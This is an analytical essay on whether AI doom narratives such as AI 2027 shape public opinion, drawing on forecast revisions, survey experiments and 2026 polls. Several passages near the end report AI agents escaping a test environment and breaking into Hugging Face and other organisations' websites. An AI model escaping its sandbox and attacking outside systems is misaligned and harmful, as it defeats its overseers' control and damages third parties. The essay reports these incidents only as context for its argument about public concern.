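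Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved. Such interviews could reveal which options officials dropped and whether a story influenced those choices. Until then, their paper supports claims about how the camps argue but cannot show how governments decide.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to treat frightening scenarios as hypotheses and to learn from the harms AI actually causes. This works if early failures are small enough to learn from, as they say most have been so far. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the first failure with superintelligence would leave no chance to learn from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this objection but don't resolve it.

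### How *AI 2027* got its date

A vivid story can also lead readers to focus on one date and overlook others. Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when his group began drafting its scenario in January 2024, meaning he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after that year. He moved his median to 2028 two months before publication. Alexander explained that the group kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, and because it "would be annoying to change". Lifland's median was later, but the scenario mainly followed Kokotajlo's view.

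The most likely year in a forecast, or mode, can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2030, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the two men's medians over the years. The earliest figures are rough, because their definitions of AGI changed:

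| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median forecast moved earlier by 29 years between 2021 and the scenario's publication, then later by about four years over the next nine months. The second change made the news. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the scenario's authors as "backpedaling" from a prediction.

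These articles treated the old most likely year as a firm prediction and compared it with a different kind of forecast. A like-for-like comparison shows that Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, and his most likely year from 2027 to around 2028 or 2029. Lifland told AXRP after the January update that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The group complained to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied any error, according to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*.

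*AI 2027* is partly responsible for the focus on its date, because it put a year in the title and the later median in its first footnote, where readers were less likely to notice it. Its authors have since admitted that they did not display their old medians prominently. Lifland thinks the title led people to focus on the date more than the group had expected. He still believes it did some good, because many readers came to accept that AGI could arrive soon.

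### If 2027 passes quietly

Some people who take the danger seriously worry that if 2028 begins and nothing dramatic has happened, the public may conclude that the whole warning was wrong, not just the date.

Weather researchers have studied this problem because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent local warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. One would expect this if people had stopped taking shelter, though casualty records do not show what the victims did.

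Surveys are more reassuring. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. People's beliefs about the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the real rate in their county, and the real rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. But people may overstate how careful they are, so the data on deaths are stronger evidence. Even on Simmons and Sutter's figures, however, repeated false alarms made people somewhat less safe without making warnings useless.

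Missed dates for a global catastrophe are less well studied. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate disaster, 48 of which had passed their date by the end of 2020. They argue that such failures damage the credibility of climate science, but they did not measure trust. *When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) reported that members of a small group became keener to win converts after the flood they expected did not come. Thomas Kelly (2025) disputes that account after examining the researchers' archives. Even if the account is accurate, it describes committed believers, while the worry about *AI 2027* concerns people who barely believed it.

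Tornado warnings are also an imperfect guide, because people receive many of them from one official source, whereas *AI 2027* is one scenario by a small group. If the events it predicts don't happen on time, that might discredit only Kokotajlo, or everyone who warns about AI if the public sees them as one movement.

How the public judges the forecast may depend on what has happened by the end of 2027. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster avoided, but not if they saw it as one that almost happened. If AI keeps moving at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace, it will be doing nearly all the coding at a leading company by the end of 2027, and the public might see the forecast as slightly early. People who have noticed little change in their own lives will be more inclined to call it false.

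Forecasters can also protect their credibility by stating probabilities. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms didn't significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. Someone who reads that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 has little reason to feel deceived if it doesn't, but the probability has to be as prominent as the date.

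## Experiments on whether warnings change beliefs about AI

Most of the warnings about AI that researchers have tested in survey experiments take no more than a few minutes to read.

### A nearer date, but little more worry

A scenario set in the near future, like *AI 2027*, presumably makes the danger feel close. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, tested whether a close date makes people more worried about losing their jobs. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another, and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no timeline.

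Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read a distant date. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, for all three dates combined, reading one of the dates made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change which policies they wanted.

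Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments, described by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it.

Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. This result doesn't establish that distant dates frighten people more, because with roughly 600 people in each group, one group can reach statistical significance by chance while another with a similar average just misses it.

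### Why a nearer date should have mattered

According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about distant things abstractly and about near things concretely. Two years before their wedding, a couple may think about love and family, but in the last week they think about seating arrangements. Similarly, someone who reads that AI will replace workers in 2060 might think about automation in general. Under this theory, a date of 2026 should make her think about her mortgage, worry more, and want the government to do something.

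The theory itself may offer one reason this did not happen. An event can be psychologically distant because it is far off in time, far away in space, happens to other people, or is unlikely. To someone who thought in March 2024 that AI could not possibly replace nurses by 2026, the event was close in time but seemed very unlikely, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

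The experiment's text also gave a date without explaining how AI would get there. *AI 2027* spends most of its length explaining how, which might make an early date more believable. The experiment shows that stating a near date is not enough to persuade readers, but it did not test whether a story that justifies the date would be more persuasive.

Experiments on the timing of AI have also had mixed results. Choi (2023) found that people saw greater risks in AI, but no greater benefits, when a text said AI's effects would come in the near future.

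Making a danger personal may work better than making it imminent. In *The As-If Machine*, people co-wrote personalised stories about cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites. These stories made the risks feel closer than a ready-made text did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Most of the change came from a drop in the number of people who felt that the issue had very little to do with them. A film cannot mention each viewer's job or commute, but viewers may make some of these connections themselves if the characters live as they do.

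### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics object to warnings about human extinction because they might distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Royal Society had a similar worry about films with humanoid robots. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi call the general claim the distraction hypothesis. It predicts that people who hear about AI catastrophes will care less about AI's current harms.

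*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether warnings change beliefs about AI. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what each group read would differ only in content.

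The catastrophe headlines modestly strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale of what AI is capable of causing, they raised the score for existential risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised the score for present harms by 0.18 in the first experiment and did not lower it in any experiment, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a drop.

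One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It was probably a fluke, because the same test in the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, and the true effect there could easily have been zero.

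People thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely, whatever they had read. Even among those who read a few headlines about extinction, neither ranking came close to reversing.

The rise of about a quarter of a point is harder to interpret because the question combined two ideas. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader who learns from a headline that AI could escape human control may raise her score without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The effect they describe as consistent is the one on capability, so their headlines may have changed what people thought possible more than what they expected.

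### Attention in newsrooms and parliaments

Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion of current and apocalyptic risks shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for individuals, who can rate both as serious. But a legislative committee with time for only one hearing on AI has to choose a subject. Newspapers have limited space on the front page, and a foundation that gives a grant for research on extinction cannot spend the same money on research into biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that apocalyptic warnings don't distract individuals from current risks, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

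Showing that talk of extinction distracts institutions is harder, because researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to hear it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps needed to make that case. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investment, and that the excitement leaves less room for present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the boom would have happened without any talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that present harms got less attention as a result. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw attention away from those harms.

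Researchers could partly test whether the distraction hypothesis is true of institutions by counting hearings, news stories and grants about bias or misinformation. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the hypothesis is true, these counts should have grown more slowly after the statement than before it. A fall in these topics' share of all AI coverage would be weaker evidence, since total coverage may have grown.

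### A mock news article

Longer texts seem to have larger effects than headlines. In May 2024, researchers gave 877 American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI. Another 829 read an article of similar length on its benefits, and 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The first article warned, among other things, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

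Participants rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The article about dangers lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, while the one about benefits raised it by 0.40. The article about dangers also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points and raised support for federal regulation of AI by 0.21. These effects are large for this area of research. The one-sentence warning that Bingaman and colleagues used in 2020 made no significant difference to support for AI.

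Two features of the experiment probably made the effects look bigger. The questions covered the same topics as the articles, so some people may have repeated what they had just read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so impatient people could stay in that group but not in the other two.

### A politician's warning

For the discussion paper *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They asked participants for their opinions and also asked them to sign a petition. Some participants read three paragraphs about automation and AI from an invented politician. In an optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. In a pessimistic version,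 the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly to continue.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the percentage-point change for people who read each version.

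| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that something should be done, but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. It raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were optimistic at the start, perhaps because the pessimists already agreed. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, describes the effects of the optimistic and balanced statements better than the effects of the pessimistic one.

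People were also vague about what they wanted politicians to do. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution by similar amounts. Battiston and colleagues contrast this with work by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of an AI system doing the tasks they did most often. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. People may form more specific demands after watching a machine do their own job than after hearing a politician talk about the economy.

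A couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in the policies they wanted. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but could have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump was elected and the German government fell between the two surveys, and these events may have made participants forget the invented politician's three paragraphs.

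### Arguments that come with replies

In all these experiments, people read either one side of the case or an even mixture prepared by the researchers. Outside an experiment, a warning about AI usually attracts replies. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* how it came across the effect of replies by accident.

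AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest of which had 500 people. It asked how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, showed each person one argument, and then asked again. One of the arguments, from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, was that people will lose control of the future to highly competent AI systems whose goals are incompatible with human welfare. Counterarguments appeared below it, such as that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

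In the first round, which included the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it also said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the group removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

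The first round had only 40 people, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain. AI Impacts calls the whole project "small and scrappy" and did not analyse it carefully. The control argument is a reason to be cautious about even the small average rise. It claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, which has nothing to do with extinction. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

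The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A reader of the post plausibly suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%. Participants' starting estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so a figure meant to alarm them may have reassured them. Writers who quote experts' probabilities to a general audience could easily make the same mistake.

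### Whole articles, an essay and a book

A few researchers have tested material closer to a full essay, though with weaker designs. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven real news items. Average estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose after every item, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed an article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a complete halt to advanced AI. Longer items tended to make more people name AI as a possible cause of extinction, with several exceptions.

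These rises are much bigger than the 1.3-point rise in AI Impacts' poll. A full article contains more evidence than a short argument, and it comes from an outlet that people may trust. But the Observatory had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after a warning can guess which answer the researchers hope for. People are also likely to name AI as a danger straight after reading that it is dangerous.

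Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI expertise and randomly gave each an excerpt from one of four texts. One was *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose for its vivid scenario of the near future. Another was a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but not significantly, and the frightening essay and the *Wired* article had similar effects. The small rise may therefore come from answering the questions twice, which suggests why a control group is important.

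Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a very large difference between the texts' effects. Experts also probably have firmer views than the public. When Field asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI was 70% after the event. The median in AI Impacts' poll, which asked a similar question, was 11%. Much of that gap must reflect who chose to attend, and the study had no comparison group.

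### From a page to a two-hour film

In *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026), a reviewer for The National Interest suggested that the documentary *The AI Doc* (2026) might convert viewers to its mixture of optimism and alarm about AI. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch a whole film about AI, or to read all of *AI 2027*, to test whether it changes their beliefs. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, comes a little closer. Its plan was to show people one of three videos and then measure their expectations about work, their views on regulation, and whether they signed up to learn new skills.

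A film probably has a bigger immediate effect on how people feel about AI than a 400-word article, because it can give them characters to care about, show how a disaster happens, and hold their attention for two hours. But the effect cannot grow in proportion to the length. Some of the extra time goes to action scenes rather than the warning, and viewers may spend some of it thinking of objections.

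A film would affect the public less than its audience because people choose which films to watch, whereas experimenters assign participants a text to read. If 5% of adults saw a film and it lowered their opinion of AI by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, as much as the mock article did, the national average would fall by only 0.04 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. To change public opinion much, a film would need to influence people who haven't seen it, through the news, conversation or politicians.

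Any effect of a film would also have to last. Most of these researchers measured beliefs within minutes of the warning, and the only follow-up among the large experiments found no remaining effect after about two months. A good film is more memorable than a statement by an invented politician, and people discuss it with friends, but they also read reviews that call it nonsense. AI Impacts' first poll suggests that an argument and its rebuttal together can leave people less worried than they were at the start.

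The four largest experiments on AI all date from 2024, and their participants knew less about AI than people do now. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys that each asked about 300 Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The co-written stories in *The As-If Machine* had their largest effects on people who knew little about the subject, so many people may now learn nothing new from a basic warning. But an early date that seemed absurd in March 2024 may be easier to believe after two more years of progress.

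The experiments on dates give little reason to expect that a film will make viewers think AI is moving faster, unless it persuades them that the date is credible. Researchers could test the effect of a story directly by paying a few thousand people to read either *AI 2027* or a scenario of similar length about something else. A month later, they could ask both groups when they expect AI to do their job and how likely they think a catastrophe is. They could then show half of each group a critical review and ask again.

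## Whether stories or events drive public concern

Public concern about AI has risen in recent years, as we would expect if dystopian stories were spreading and making people worry. But several other changes over the same period could also explain the rise. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. More people now expect AI to destroy jobs, AI agents have broken into the computers of real organisations, and the heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

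Commentators often attribute public concern about AI to stories. In June 2023, Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* claimed that science fiction had "enhanced these fears" by leading people to associate AI with machines like the Terminator. It cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 16 May in which 61% of Americans said AI could threaten the future of civilisation. But the article also mentions a March open letter in which leading researchers and executives warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", and a Senate hearing on regulating AI held on the same day as the poll. It adds that people's main worry is losing their jobs. Any of these could have produced the 61% result, and the magazine had no way to tell how people would have answered without films like *The Terminator*.

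### Five polls on whether AI is moving too fast

The timing of polls offers a rough test of whether stories drive concern, because a story cannot cause an opinion that people held before it came out. At least five national polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast. Fox News (2026) polled registered voters in January, and Gottfried and colleagues reported a Pew Research Center survey. YouGov asked twice for *The Economist* (*Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026; *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively*, 2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) described a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

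| Poll (2026) | Sample | What people were judging | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI in the United States | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | How AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Adult citizens | The pace of AI development | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | How AI is advancing | 65% | 22% | 1% |
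| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | The development of AI technology in the United States | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew published its result in June, so it is easy to mistake for a summer reading, but the interviews took place in February.

Most voters already thought AI was moving too fast in January, so neither the viral essays nor the break-in that followed created that majority. Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* and Citrini Research's memo went viral in February, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. As early as 2023, 72% of voters in Axios' *Exclusive poll* wanted to slow AI down.

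The test provides much less evidence about older stories. *The Terminator* came out 41 years before January 2026 and *AI 2027* nine months before, so either could have contributed to the 60% in the Fox News poll. The essays and the breach could also have made people more worried without changing their answers, because people who already thought AI was moving too fast could only give the same answer again.

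### Why the polls do not form a trend

The table seems to show concern rising until May and then easing, but the easing may be due entirely to a "not sure" option in the June poll. Between YouGov's May and June polls, three weeks apart, the share saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65%. The May answers add up to 100%, while the June answers leave out 12% of people, who presumably said they were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion in June, 74% said "too fast", slightly more than in May.

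The same problem makes it hard to judge the effect of the Hugging Face breach by comparing Pew's 63% in February, before the breach, with AP-NORC's 64% in September, after it. Both organisations surveyed all adults, using panels they recruit at random. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly all of its respondents. If Pew had made its unsure respondents choose, its figure could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%. If they had split like everyone else, it would have been 75%, and the September result would look like a large drop.

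The wording could also have affected the answers in other ways. Only Fox News and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, and they found the largest shares of people who thought it was moving too slowly, at 6% and 8%. Naming the country may have reminded some people of the race with China. Fox News also asked about the use of AI, and someone could welcome faster research but object to a chatbot at her doctor's office.

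The samples differ too. Fox News surveyed only registered voters. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who volunteer to take surveys, according to its description of a July poll, and adjusts the results to resemble the population. The Fox News and AP-NORC polls each have a margin of error of about three points, so chance alone could produce a four-point gap between them, even if they had asked identical questions of identical populations.

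Polls disagree about which age group is more likely to say AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said so, compared with 64% of those under 30. Fox News also found that older voters were more likely to say so. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in the AP-NORC poll, with 70% of people under 30 saying so and 60% of those aged 60 and over. Young people may have become more worried over the summer, or the pollsters may have reached different kinds of young people.

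### What repeated questions show

A pollster who asks the same question in the same way can measure change much better. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, with a small change in wording after 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down the results by age. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

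| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Summer 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Aged 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Aged 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Nearly all the overall increase came in the eight months after December 2022. Old films cannot explain this jump by themselves, because people had been watching them all along. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the December survey, is the most obvious new influence. But the experts' warnings and at least two popular films about dangerous AI, *M3GAN* and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, also appeared in those months, so the timing alone does not show what caused the increase.

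Average public concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, even though *AI 2027*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the viral essays of February 2026 all appeared in that period. If they frightened many people, others must have become calmer. The same reasoning applies to the rival explanations. Far more people started using chatbots, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. If either change made many people more concerned, others must have become less so.

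The average combines opposite changes in two age groups. Concern among people under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell by 9. Fear for jobs may explain part of the rise among the young, since the share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. It does not explain the fall among the older group, who also became slightly more likely to expect fewer jobs. A story that frightened everyone who came across it would not explain this pattern either, unless it mostly reached the young.

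Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Pew's measure of how many people are more concerned than excited about AI rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026. People can apparently come to expect more harm from AI without becoming more concerned than excited, so anyone who claims that a film or an incident raised "concern" needs to specify which kind.

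Neither question has yet measured the effect of the breach at Hugging Face, because Pew finished its interviews in June. If Pew waits until the summer of 2027 to ask again, any change will reflect a year of incidents, films, job losses and new products. A monthly survey would be more useful, because a jump in concern in the weeks after a breach, with no similar jump after a popular film, would be good evidence that events matter more than stories.

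### Jobs, data centres and break-ins

Few people seem to base their opinion of AI's speed on harm they have suffered themselves. In the Fox News poll, 20% of voters said AI had harmed them, 26% said it had helped, and 53% said it had not made much difference. Even if everyone who felt harmed thought AI was moving too fast, they would be only a third of the people who held that view. Regular use cannot explain most distrust of AI either. YouGov's *Most Americans say AI (artificial intelligence) will reduce number jobs in US* (2026) found in February that only 23% of Americans used AI regularly, while 58% had little or no trust in it.

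Most of the worry must therefore be about other people or the future, so stories could influence it. But people can also fear for the future because of what they hear at work. In YouGov's May poll, 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on. Of those very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 35% of those not worried at all. Fear of losing a job may make people pessimistic about AI, or people who already dislike AI may be quicker to fear for their jobs.

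Data centres may also cause concern about AI, for reasons that have little to do with science fiction. In exit polls for the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Earlier polling by CBS News linked this opposition to fears about the environment and resource use. Someone who worries about her water supply might resent AI without thinking about superintelligence. Here too, concern about AI could instead cause the opposition to data centres, since voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose them.

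The incidents of 2026 are harder to separate from the stories, because the incidents resemble them. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Pointer reports that agents from major companies also breached the websites of research institutions and government agencies. OpenAI then cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. News of the cancellation can have had little effect on the AP-NORC poll, because *The Wall Street Journal* reported it on 28 September, the final day of interviews.

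After these incidents, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked Americans to rate several dangers. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33%, the lowest share for any of the dangers, saw a high risk of human extinction, the ending of *AI 2027*. The most common fear was of something AI had just done, which fits the idea that events drive concern. But people feared hackers long before 2026, and without an earlier poll using the same list, nobody can tell how many of the 73% changed their minds because of the breaches.

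Belief in the most extreme stories is also unlikely to explain most of the concern. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and half disagreed. So at least 43% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast without accepting that claim. Milder stories could still have influenced them, or the extreme ones could have left them vaguely uneasy.

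### What people searched for

Unlike annual polls, internet search records can show what people looked up in the days after an event. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk, but were very low even then. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose when newspapers reported the deaths of people who had been talking to chatbots, including reports in April 2023 about a Belgian man and in October 2024 about a 14-year-old in Florida. The biggest rise followed reports in August 2025 about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation",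 which had been near zero until then, rose at the same time.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that stories about a recognisable harm made the public interested in regulating AI, while warnings of extinction did not. The timing supports this conclusion, since experts had warned about extinction for more than two years without a visible effect on searches for regulation, but searches rose within weeks of the reports about one boy's death.

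But Google Trends shows only relative popularity. It sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so a line near zero means that a phrase was rare compared with the most popular one, though thousands of people might still have searched for it. The choice of phrase also matters, because somebody frightened by *AI 2027* would probably search for its title or ask whether AI will kill us all, and neither search would count towards "AI extinction".

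A search also does not show what the person thinks. Some people who typed "AI suicide" were probably looking for a news report they had heard about, and lobbyists who oppose regulation also search for "AI regulation". People who have already made up their minds may not search at all. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting political action. Their data are good evidence of which events caught people's attention, but they do not reliably show what made people worried.

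Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025, which complicates the contrast between stories and events. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to the news about suicides. If they are right, some people read about a teenager and a chatbot and then searched for AI extinction. Nothing in the news report would suggest that connection, so these readers may have brought it from a story they already knew.

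### Stories as a way of reading events

Perhaps, then, events prompt people to worry, and they use stories to interpret those events. Researchers call such an interpretation a frame. Hardly anyone witnessed the breach of Hugging Face, and those who heard about it could see it as a machine escaping from its makers, as in *The Terminator*, or as a careless company failing to secure its own test. Someone who sees an escape will probably want to stop the machine, while someone who sees carelessness may think a fine is enough.

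An interview with a respondent to the AP-NORC poll shows how stories and events can mix. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. His fear has an obvious source in his work. The film may have made it worse, or he may have used it to explain a feeling he already had, which Jenny Kitzinger found people often do with fiction.

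The chatbot suicides suggest that an event can attract attention without a famous film, since few films had prepared people for that danger. But years of news about social media harming teenagers had given parents another frame for it, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out. Frames from films may also matter less as people gain experience with AI, since the Budapest students who had used ChatGPT relied on them less.

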